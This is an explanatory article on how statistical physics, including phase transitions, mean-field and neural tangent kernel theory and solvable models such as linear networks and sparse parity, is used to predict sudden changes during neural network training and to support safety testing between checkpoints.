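# Predicting sudden changes in neural network training with statistical physics

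## Training as a physical system, and what counts as a prediction

Statistical physics is the study of how large numbers of simple parts, such as the molecules in a pan of water, produce behavior that no single part has. Its best-known subject is the phase transition, in which a slight change of temperature or pressure turns one kind of collective behavior into another. Physicists began applying the same mathematics to artificial neural networks in the 1980s, and to the deep networks behind modern AI around 2015. During training, a network sometimes suddenly acquires an ability, or a harmful pattern of behavior, after a long period with no apparent change. One hope is that a theory of sudden collective change could give some warning of this.

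### How a network trains

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input (an image, a stretch of text) into an output (a label, a guess at the next word). The formula contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one artificial neuron acts on another, and a large language model has billions. Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, set out the usual procedure for an audience of physicists. Take a set of examples with known right answers, score how far the network's output falls from the right answer on each, and average the scores. That average is the loss:

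L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output on example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch between the two. For a language model, the right answer is the next word in the text.

Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in the direction of every parameter, and then moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

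θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Using the whole dataset for every step would take far too much computation, so each step uses a small random sample of examples, called a batch. The slope measured on a batch points only roughly downhill, so the parameters follow a jittery path. A training run consists of many thousands of these steps. During the run, engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, which they or other researchers can return to later. A number called the seed fixes the random starting point and the order of the batches, so comparing two runs that differ only in seed shows how much the outcome depends on chance.

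A neural network in training is unusually convenient for a physicist to study. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the equation of motion is known and that anyone running the experiment can record every weight and every gradient. They argue that the difficulty is complexity, since training involves billions of coupled quantities, even though each rule governing them is simple.

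### The translation into physics

A network in training drifts toward low loss while the randomness of the batches disturbs it, much as a warm physical system drifts toward low energy while heat randomly disturbs it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives a long table of corresponding terms based on this resemblance. A shortened version follows, with a column for where the match is loose.

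| In training | In physics | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Interacting parts, such as the atoms of a magnet | Parameters in different layers do different jobs |
| Loss | Energy | The loss depends on the data and changes when engineers change the training recipe |
| Training examples | Irregularities frozen into a material | Real data have structure, while solvable theories often assume random data |
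| Noise from random batches | Temperature | The noise is stronger in some directions than in others and varies as the parameters move |
| A broad region of low loss | A state of high entropy, meaning one with many arrangements | Rescaling the weights can change the apparent breadth and leave the outputs alone |
| A very large network | A very large number of particles | A network can grow in width, in depth or in the data it learns from |

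The parameters count as interacting because the best value of one weight depends on the values of the others. The temperature entry is the least certain, so physicists usually call it an "effective" temperature. Real heat pushes a system equally in all directions, and a system left alone at a fixed temperature eventually settles into equilibrium, where the probability of each arrangement follows a simple law. Huang and Deng stress that training does not necessarily reach equilibrium.

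### Phases, order parameters and free energy

Water can be a solid, a liquid or a vapor, and each phase has properties that the others lack. To describe a change of phase, physicists choose a control parameter, which can be varied, such as temperature, and an order parameter, a measurable quantity that is near zero in one phase and clearly different from zero in the other. For boiling water, the usual order parameter is based on density. At ordinary pressure, the density drops discontinuously at the boiling point, by a factor of more than a thousand. A jump of this kind marks a first-order transition.

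A magnet can show both main types of transition. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) uses a simplified magnet whose atoms can point only up or down. The order parameter is the magnetization, the degree to which the atoms line up. If the magnet cools with no outside magnetic field, it goes through a continuous transition, in which the magnetization stays at zero down to a critical temperature and then grows without a jump. A first-order transition occurs if the magnet is kept cold while an outside field turns slowly from up to down. As the field passes through zero, the magnetization jumps from a positive value to an equally large negative one.

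As a system approaches a continuous transition, its fluctuations spread over longer and longer distances, and this growth can be measured before the new phase appears. A first-order transition may not give this warning.

Free energy determines which of two phases is more probable. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), so a single low-energy arrangement is more likely than a single high-energy one. But there may be vastly more high-energy arrangements. For a phase with W arrangements, all of energy E, the free energy F = E − T ln W accounts for both the energy and the number of arrangements, and the phase with the lowest F is the most probable. Similarly, a neural network can end up at a solution with slightly worse loss if far more parameter settings achieve it.

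A toy calculation shows how quantities that vary smoothly can produce a sharp switch. Suppose a system of N parts has two phases, an ordered one with a single arrangement of energy 0 and a disordered one with 2^N arrangements, each of energy N. Their free energies at temperature T are 0 and N(1 − T ln 2), which are equal at T = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The odds of finding the system disordered are e^(N(ln 2 − 1/T)) to one. At a temperature 5% above the crossing, those odds are about 1.4 to one with ten parts and about 200 trillion to one with a thousand. With a thousand parts at 5% below the crossing, the odds favor the ordered phase at least as strongly.

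### Why a strict transition needs infinite size

In the toy system, the odds vary smoothly with temperature for any finite N, and the same is true of finite systems in general. Every thermodynamic quantity derives from a sum of terms like e^(−E/T), and Kadanoff explains that a finite sum of such terms can have no kinks or jumps, while an infinite sum can. Strictly speaking, then, no finite system can have a phase transition. In 1937, the audience at a meeting in memory of the physicist Johannes van der Waals still disagreed about whether the standard formula could produce a sharp transition at all, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

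A phase transition in a finite system is a steep but smooth change, which gets steeper as the system grows. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) puts the number of molecules in a bucket of water at around 10^25, and at that size the change from water to ice is so steep that nobody could tell it from a jump.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for transitions in neural networks, adapted from the study of materials. The researcher measures the order parameter in systems of several sizes from one family, then plots a ratio built from its fluctuations against the control parameter. If there is a real transition, the curves for different sizes cross at about the same point, and the peak in the fluctuations keeps growing with size. If there is only a smooth crossover, the peak levels off. A single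 training run at one size, even a flagship run, cannot distinguish the two, however steep its curve. Bi and colleagues criticize machine-learning papers for commonly fitting an S-shaped curve to one run and declaring a transition. The right definition of "size" is not obvious, since making a network wider or deeper gives a different kind of model, so they enlarge the task and leave the network unchanged.

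Many researchers use "phase transition" more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, applies the term to any qualitative shift in behavior or internal structure, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. This is reasonable for a survey, but the theorems about phase transitions in statistical physics don't apply to a change that is a phase transition only in this looser sense.

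Equilibrium theory predicts the phase a system should end up in at a given temperature or amount of data, but not when it will get there. Very clean water can stay liquid well below 0°C until something triggers freezing. Networks show a similar delay in grokking, where accuracy on new examples rises long after the network has memorized its training examples. Someone watching a training run wants to know the step at which the change will happen, and to predict that, a theory has to describe how the network changes over time as well as the phase it ends up in.

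### From spin glasses to deep networks

In an ordinary magnet, neighboring atoms lower their energy by pointing the same way. In a spin glass, some pairs lower their energy by pointing the same way and others by pointing opposite ways, in an irregular pattern, and no arrangement satisfies every pair. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used this physics to build a network that stores memories. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) describes the memories as lying at the bottoms of slopes in the energy, so that recalling one is like rolling downhill. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky then used spin-glass theory to work out the network's phases. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2023), Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disordered systems, calls their papers extremely important because they showed that theorists could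 understand such a model completely. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reports that recall works up to about 0.14 random memories per neuron, and that beyond this load the memories are no longer stable states.

Hopfield's network keeps its weights fixed while the neurons change. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner instead held the data fixed and asked what fraction of all possible weights would fit them. The modern dictionary takes this form. For the perceptron, a network with a single neuron, Gabrié and colleagues report that this fraction falls to zero at two random examples per weight, or at about 0.83 if each weight can only be +1 or −1. The timeline in *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) credits Géza Györgyi with showing in 1990 that a perceptron can pass abruptly from bad to good performance on new examples, and this is its first entry on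 sudden learning. Interest revived in the 2010s with the success of deep networks, and later that decade mathematicians and physicists began to prove some of the old perceptron results rigorously. Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). Gabrié and colleagues concede that the classical method apparently falls short of describing how general deep networks learn, and most of the exact results still concern simplified networks.

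### Changes between examinations

AI companies periodically test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), company policies usually schedule these tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, Anthropic ran its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The last test gives a reasonable upper limit on what the model can do now if abilities grow steadily, but not if an ability can appear within a small fraction of the interval between tests. Barez and colleagues conclude that testing intermediate checkpoints gives limited assurance about the final model.

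Engineers can watch the loss between tests because they have it at every step, but it is an average over many skills, so the sudden arrival of one skill can be hidden by gradual improvement in the others. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss from this stage an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength when pretraining ends. But this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Engineers therefore need other signals, ideally ones that change early enough for somebody to run an extra test or stop the run.

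### Four achievements that go by one name

Papers in this field use "predict" in several senses, which differ in how much the researcher knew before committing to an answer.

The most common evidence for prediction is an explanation made after the event. A researcher takes the checkpoints of a finished run, knows when the ability appeared, and looks for an internal quantity that moved beforehand. This can teach us a lot about the mechanism, but it is weak evidence for a warning system. Among hundreds of measurable quantities, a few will have moved first by chance, and the researcher has usually looked only at runs in which the ability appeared. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for early warnings from inside networks is of this kind.

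Detection means recognizing a change while it is under way, from the data available up to that moment. It is easily mistaken for a forecast but gives no advance notice, though it can still trigger an examination weeks ahead of schedule. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in seed and tried to predict when each would form induction heads, the components that continue a repeated pattern by copying. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models from earliest to latest almost perfectly, but its median lead time was 50 steps, in runs where the heads formed after several thousand. Howe calls it "a nowcast, not a forecast". A rule based on an earlier-forming component ranked the models equally well, with a median lead time of 975 steps.

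A forecast made during a training run must specify the event and the period in which it will happen, before it happens. Its usefulness depends on the lead time and the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate matters because a rule that raises an alarm in every run will catch every transition. Measuring this rate requires runs in which the event never happens.

Extrapolation from small models to large ones comes even earlier, before the large run begins. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate loss to model size, data and computation, predict average loss well. As physics would suggest, extrapolating a single ability can fail if a transition lies between the largest model measured and the model in question, because a curve fitted to the smaller models may show no sign of the transition. A calculation from theory can avoid curve-fitting if the theorist fixes its constants in advance. If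 the constants come from the large run itself, the calculation is an explanation after the event, however exact the mathematics.

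## Mean-field theory of very wide networks

A mean-field theory replaces the separate influences on each part of a system with their average. For a magnet this is usually an approximation, because an atom has only a few close neighbors and their average fluctuates. A neuron in a wide network takes input from every neuron in the layer below, often thousands, so the average hardly fluctuates. Theorists can therefore predict some of a very wide network's behavior from its recipe alone, before training and without fitting any constants.

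### Why averages become exact

Take a network with N neurons in each layer, where every neuron connects to all the neurons in the layer below. The input to neuron i in layer l+1 is

zᵢ(l+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ(l)) + bᵢ

The Wᵢⱼ are weights, bᵢ is a constant offset (the bias), and φ is the activation function, a fixed curve that turns a neuron's input into its output. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Before training, the computer draws every weight and bias at random from Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. The variance is σ_w²/N for the weights and σ_b² for the biases. Dividing the weight variance by N stops the sum from growing as the layer gets wider.

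By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian, whatever the shape of φ. By the law of large numbers, an average over the neurons of a layer approaches its expected value. The error is of order 1/√N for N neurons, or roughly 10% for a hundred neurons and 1% for ten thousand. The inputs to the many neurons of one random network have the same distribution as the inputs to one neuron across many random networks, a property Bahri and colleagues call self-averaging. A single number, the variance q(l) of the inputs, then describes the strength of the signal in layer l.

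To get from one layer to the next, square the sum above and average over the random weights. The cross terms vanish, because the weights are independent and have mean zero. What remains is

q(l+1) = σ_w² E[φ(√q(l) ζ)²] + σ_b²

where ζ is a Gaussian number with variance 1 and E is the average over it. With an activation function such as tanh, q settles after some layers at a steady value q*.

### Order and chaos

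A useful network must also keep different inputs apart. Let c(l) be the correlation between the signals that two inputs produce in layer l, with c = 1 if the signals are identical. Once q has settled, the same averaging gives

q* c(l+1) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²

where u and v are Gaussian numbers with variance q* and correlation c(l). Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always solves this equation. If two inputs differ slightly, a small difference δ in a neuron's input becomes a difference φ′δ in its output, φ′ being the slope of the activation function. Squaring and averaging again shows that each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two signals by

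χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²]

If χ is below 1, the network is in an ordered phase. All inputs converge as they pass through the layers, so the deep layers respond to every input in the same way. If χ is above 1, the network is in a chaotic phase, where even very similar inputs drift apart. The boundary χ = 1 is often called the edge of chaos.

This is a continuous phase transition with the weight variance as control parameter, and ε = 1 − c, measured deep in the network, can serve as the order parameter. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives its behavior for nearly identical inputs as ε(l+1) = χε(l) − κε(l)², where κ depends on how curved the activation function is. The steady states are ε = 0 and ε = (χ − 1)/κ, so ε grows from zero without a jump as χ passes 1. In the ordered phase, ε shrinks like e^(−l/ξ), and the depth scale ξ = −1/ln χ grows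 without limit as χ approaches 1. This growth is the counterpart of the spreading fluctuations that precede a continuous transition in a magnet.

Training computes the gradient by sending the error at the output back through the same weights and slopes, so the squared gradient also changes by a factor of χ per layer. The gradient vanishes with depth in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase.

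The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Half of all inputs are positive, so E[φ′²] = 1/2 and χ is half the weight variance. The squared gradient keeps its size across layers only when the variance is 2, which makes χ equal to 1. With a variance of 1.8, χ is 0.9, and after 100 layers the squared gradient has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size, so the first layers learn almost nothing. With a variance of 2.2, it grows about 14,000-fold over the same 100 layers.

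In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by training networks and found that random networks can be trained exactly when information can travel through them. In Bahri and colleagues' plot of training accuracy against depth and weight variance, a curve at six times the depth scale closely follows the edge of the trainable region. A stricter condition requires the network to preserve errors in every direction, not just on average. Researchers used this condition to train a convolutional network (a type used for images) with 10,000 layers.

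Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, add skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it, and normalization, which rescales the signals. They also have attention, through which each position in a text draws information from other positions. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) extends the calculation to all these parts. It locates a trainable region, with small initial weights and strong skip connections, between one failure in which the representations of all positions become alike and another in which attention concentrates on very few positions. In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) found that gradients grow only as a power of depth with standard normalization, but much faster when a tanh-like function replaces it. Alekseev's calculation matched measurements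 in deep vision transformers and explains why designs without normalization need careful tuning.

These are predictions in the strong sense, since they are calculated before the run. But they describe networks with random weights, and the only information they use about the task is the size and similarity of the inputs. An engineer can use them to rule out training recipes that will stall, but not to predict what a successful run will learn or when.

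Even for random networks, the theory requires width to be large compared with depth. On the infinite-width boundary, squared gradients should keep their size. In tanh networks of width 64, Caesar found that the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was only 0.08 of its value at the output. At finite width, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by a slightly random factor, and a product of such factors usually shrinks even if they average 1. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. In this network, the squared gradient typically shrinks to about e^(−1.7 × depth/width) of its value at the output, a loss of less than 2% for 100 layers of width 10,000. Correcting for finite width N by raising the weight variance at the boundary by about 8/N brings the median at width 64 back up to 0.83.

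### The lazy limit

Once training starts, the weights are no longer independent random numbers, and the theory has to follow them. What happens at infinite width depends on how the size of the output and the learning rate scale with N. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show this:

f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Each φ(wᵢ·x) is a feature, meaning one neuron's response to the input. The numbers aᵢ and wᵢ start at ordinary size, and s is a scale factor.

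The conventional choice is s = 1/√N, with a learning rate that does not depend on N. One training step then changes each wᵢ by an amount of order 1/√N. Each neuron's change alters the output by about 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N, but all N contributions have the same sign, so the output changes by an amount of order 1. With ten thousand neurons, each feature may shift by 1% while the output goes from wrong to right. At infinite width the features do not change, which is called the lazy regime.

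The neural tangent kernel describes training in this limit. It is a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. For any network trained in very small steps, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) ∂L/∂f(xᵢ)

In an ordinary network Θ changes as the weights move, so the equation is hard to solve. In the lazy limit Θ stays fixed, and Huang and Deng show how to compute it layer by layer, using Gaussian averages like those in the formulas for q and χ. If the loss is also squared error, the equation is linear, and theorists can solve it for the whole course of training and the error on new examples.

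In this solution, the training loss cannot stay on a plateau and then drop suddenly. The errors on the training set split into independent parts, each of which decays exponentially at its own rate, so the loss is a sum of terms like e^(−2λt). Such a sum always falls fastest at the beginning and then ever more slowly. Accuracy can still jump, because it is the fraction of correct answers, and smoothly changing outputs may cross the threshold for many examples at about the same time.

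More importantly, a network in the lazy limit learns no new internal features. Researchers disagree about what feature learning is, but Simon and colleagues note that every definition requires the hidden activity on a given example to change from its initial value. In the lazy limit, it does not change. To copy repeated text, an induction head needs an attention pattern that random weights do not supply, so the lazy equations cannot describe how it forms. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, make a similar point about the related theory of wide networks as Gaussian processes, where the internal representations do not depend on the training target. In that theory, a network would have the same internal representations whether it was trained to sort photographs by species or by brightness.

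Networks with frozen features can still perform well. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that infinite-width kernels outperform finite networks in many experiments, although there are counterexamples, and convolutional networks often do better at finite width. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a network has formed new features. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models is nearly lazy, which is plausible because pretraining has already built the features that fine-tuning uses. But a theory with fixed features leaves out most of what researchers would want to predict about pretraining.

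### Limits in which features change

Now suppose s = 1/N and the learning rate is proportional to N. The gradient for each wᵢ is of order 1/N, so a step moves wᵢ by an amount of order 1. Together the N neurons again change the output by an amount of order 1, but this time every feature also changes substantially. The output starts near zero because it is an average of N random terms that almost cancel.

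The output scale also affects training in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. With an output multiplier of 30, the weights hardly move, though the loss falls. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions that the target network uses.

For one hidden layer, theorists can replace the list of neurons with a density ρ(a, w), which gives the share of neurons with each combination of weights. It evolves according to

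∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

This equation describes a crowd in which everyone walks downhill on a surface Ψ. The surface depends on the network's current errors, and therefore on ρ, so it changes shape as the crowd moves. This feedback makes the equation nonlinear, and the argument that excluded plateaus in the lazy limit no longer applies. With added uniform random noise of strength λ, and under certain mathematical conditions, the crowd settles into the distribution that minimizes the free energy, which here is the loss plus λ∫ρ ln ρ. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) cites earlier experiments, on the classification of Gaussian data and on ReLU networks, in which the density equation closely matched actual training.

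According to *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025), the standard mean-field scalings make signals or gradients vanish in deep networks. The maximal-update parameterization avoids this by keeping the factor 1/√N in the hidden layers and using 1/N only at the output, with learning rates adjusted to match. Simon and colleagues report that every way of scaling with width that avoids stalled or diverging training either freezes the features or lets them evolve, and maximal-update scaling lets them evolve. It also keeps the best learning rate nearly constant across widths, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

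A scaling rule alone does not yield a training curve. For deep networks, theorists get one from dynamical mean-field theory, a method first developed for spin glasses. It follows one representative neuron through the whole run. At the start, the neuron's input is pure Gaussian noise. Later the network keeps reusing weights that have already shaped its earlier activity, so the input acquires a memory. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, give the equations. With constants left out, the part of the input that arrives through the initial weights is

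h₀(t) = u(t) + Σₛ R(t, s) g(s)

Here g(s) is the error signal that reached the neuron at an earlier step s. The response R(t, s) measures how much a small nudge at step s would alter the activity at step t. The correlation of the noise u between steps t and s is C(t, s), the average product of a neuron's activities at the two steps. Weight changes since the start of training add another sum over past steps, weighted by C.

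C and R are averages over the same neurons whose behavior they determine, so the equations are self-consistent. To solve them, a computer starts from a guess for C and R, simulates many representative neurons, recalculates the averages, and repeats until they stop changing. This gives the loss at every training step and the similarity between the network's internal responses to any two inputs, without training a large network. Lauditi and colleagues add a parameter γ to the scaling, with an output factor of 1/(γN) and a learning rate proportional to γ²N. Taking γ toward zero recovers the lazy limit.

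The equations that predict a network's training take a lot of computation to solve, because C needs an entry for every pair of examples at every pair of steps. A thousand examples followed over a thousand steps make a million combinations of example and step, so C has a trillion entries for each layer. At that size, training the network can easily take less computation than solving the equations. Lauditi and colleagues acknowledge that the exact equations for the spectrum of the weights are often too hard to solve on realistic tasks.

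At infinite width, the effects of the random starting weights also average out, so two runs that see the same data in the same order follow the same curve. In Howe's language models, changing only the seed shifted the step at which induction heads formed. Data order may account for some of that spread, but an infinite-width theory of this kind cannot explain the rest. The usual limit also holds the amount of data fixed while width goes to infinity, so the network can always fit its training set perfectly. Simon and colleagues point out that in practice widths are far smaller than datasets.

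### How closely finite networks follow the limits

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, measured how far the neural tangent kernel turns from its initial direction during training. They trained convolutional networks to tell airplanes from frogs, varying the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the number of channels, the counterpart of width, from 16 to 256. In general, the deeper the network relative to its width, the more the kernel turned. In fully connected networks that started on the boundary or in the chaotic phase, the kernel stayed nearly constant when depth was small compared with width, as the theory requires.

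In the ordered phase, the kernel hardly varied from one random start to another, which is one sign that a network is close to the infinite-width limit. Yet at 256 channels, the amount of turning during training rose tenfold with depth. This may be partly because deep ordered networks need more training steps. Still, agreement with the theory at the start of a run does not guarantee agreement at the end. The experiment is small, with one task and three seeds per setting. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) also cites several studies that found considerable deviations in finite networks.

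Lauditi and colleagues put the feature-learning equations to a harder test, using the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches signals in different directions. In a random matrix, these values fill a continuous band with a sharp edge. Training strengthens a few directions, and when one becomes strong enough, its singular value leaves the band. This escape is a phase transition, and the theory gives the training step at which it happens. For a tanh network with three hidden layers and ten-dimensional inputs, the calculated growth of the escaped values matched actual training. In networks without activation functions, escape times varied much less with width under maximal-update scaling than under lazy scaling.

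In this case, mean-field theory predicts when the weights will change abruptly during training. Nobody has shown that this change reliably precedes a new ability. But if it happens at nearly the same training step at all widths, a researcher could measure that step in a narrow network and look for the change around the same step in a wide one.

Solving the equations for a harder image task would have taken too much computation, so Lauditi and colleagues checked only the theory's qualitative predictions. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A few singular values separated from a stable band, and networks of width 256 behaved much like networks of width 2,048. The predictions failed for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with many more classes, and failed more clearly for small GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion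 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the language models, training reshaped the whole band. Lauditi and colleagues suspect that the large number of outputs is the cause. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in this case, while one of the models tested was only 768 neurons wide. Their theory for networks with so many outputs covers only a single training step in networks without activation functions.

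## Solvable models in which learning is sudden

In the lazy limit, the training loss falls fastest at the beginning, so a theory of sudden learning has to start from networks whose features change. Solving the general equations for such networks usually takes too much computation to be practical. But theorists can solve a few small models exactly, or almost exactly, that still learn in jumps. These models show what determines when a jump happens and what we would need to know to predict it.

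### A linear network that learns in steps

The simplest example is a two-layer network with no activation function. Its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weight matrices, so it can represent only what a single matrix could. Training is still nonlinear, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the whole course of training for such networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

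They first split the task into independent patterns. A pattern pairs a direction in the input with a direction in the output, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together in the training data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the patterns, the network learns each pattern as if the others did not exist. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that carry one pattern through the two layers. Gradient descent in very small steps gives

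τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength a = w₁w₂ with which the network reproduces the pattern obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The same equation describes a population that grows until it runs out of food. While a is tiny, its growth is proportional to a and therefore tiny too. Growth is fastest at a = s/2 and fades as a approaches s. The time to get from a starting value a₀ to a value a is

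t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

The network has half learned the pattern (a = s/2) at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, this is 3.45τ for a pattern of strength 1 and 6.21τ for a pattern of strength 0.5. The network therefore learns strong patterns first, and if the strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls in separate steps.

Smaller starting weights make the jump look sharper. For a pattern of strength 1, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2τ whatever the starting value, but a starting value of one millionth delays the halfway point to 6.9τ. The curve is smooth throughout, so this is a phase transition only in the loose sense.

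Learning also continues during the plateau. In the first 1.16τ, a grows tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, while the pattern's contribution to the loss, which is proportional to (s − a)², falls by less than 2%. Someone who could measure a would see it grow exponentially at the rate 2s/τ and could predict when the loss would drop.

Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also closely approximates training from small random weights, which are not aligned with the patterns. A network with tanh activations followed similar curves on the same task, though they warn that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

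### Hidden units that start out alike

A different kind of plateau occurs when several hidden units perform the same function. Theorists study it by training one network, the student, on random inputs labeled by a fixed network of similar design, the teacher. Because they chose the teacher's weights, they can easily measure how closely the student resembles it.

Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, used a student whose output is the unweighted sum of its hidden units, so training changes only the weights from the inputs to those units. Training uses each example once. The order parameters are the overlaps Jᵢ·Bₙ between the weights of student unit i and teacher unit n, and the corresponding overlaps between pairs of student units. The error depends on the student's weights only through these overlaps. When the number of inputs is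 very large, the overlaps follow a small set of deterministic differential equations.

With three units in each network, the student quickly learns what the three teacher units have in common. Every student unit then overlaps equally with every teacher unit, by 1/√15 or about 0.26, and the error levels off at about 0.0203. To reduce the error further, each student unit has to specialize by imitating a different teacher unit. The symmetric state is unstable, so a slight initial difference between a student unit's overlaps with the teacher units grows exponentially. At first, this specialization leaves the error on its plateau, because each student unit overlaps more with one teacher unit but less with the others.

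For small learning rates, the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate. It also depends on the initial preferences. These grow exponentially, so making them ten times smaller at the start lengthens the plateau by a fixed amount. In a network with N inputs, the initial preferences are random numbers of order 1/√N, so two runs with the same teacher and training settings can leave the plateau at different times just because their random seeds differ.

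These equations describe training over time. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, by Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, analyzes almost the same model at equilibrium. The control parameter is the amount of data, measured by α, the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature of the training noise. The results are exact when that temperature is high. With two hidden units, specialization grows continuously from zero once α passes about 23.7. With three or more, the transition is first-order. For five units, a specialized state first appears at α ≈ 44.3 and has the lower free energy from 46.6 onward, but the unspecialized state remains stable against small disturbances until 62.8.

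Between α = 46.6 and α = 62.8, a network can be stuck in the worse, unspecialized state, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. This range widens quickly with the number of hidden units K. For large K, the transition occurs near α = 69, but the unspecialized state persists up to α = 4πK. With 100 hidden units, that is about 1,257, or 18 times as much data as the transition requires.

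### Targets that give no partial credit

Some tasks produce long plateaus because a nearly correct solution is no better than a random guess. The standard example is sparse parity. Each input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k bits whose positions the network has to learn. If k = 3 and the network multiplies two of the right bits and one other bit, the product matches the right answer exactly half the time, the same as if it used none of the right bits. With n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions, and only one does better than chance.

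Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on small versions of this problem, with up to 30 bits and k up to 4. All of them could solve it, and the number of steps they needed grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger power for larger k. In most cases the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

Barak and colleagues give good reasons to think that the network makes gradual progress before it succeeds, rather than searching blindly until it gets lucky. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but in a million trials none did. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw. Their analysis shows that the average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the first step, and that training gradually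 amplifies the difference. For one simplified network, they proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the time before success.

The task alone does not determine whether there is a plateau. In two of the wider networks, whose activation function was a polynomial, the error fell steadily from the start.

Most targets lie somewhere between parity and a task where every bit of progress pays. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four variables hidden among d inputs:

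z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first function is a staircase. Its single-variable term gives the network a strong signal about z₁. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and the later variables follow in the same way. The second function is a parity, and the network has to find all four of its variables together. With 100 inputs, the initial signal about them is only of order 0.001.

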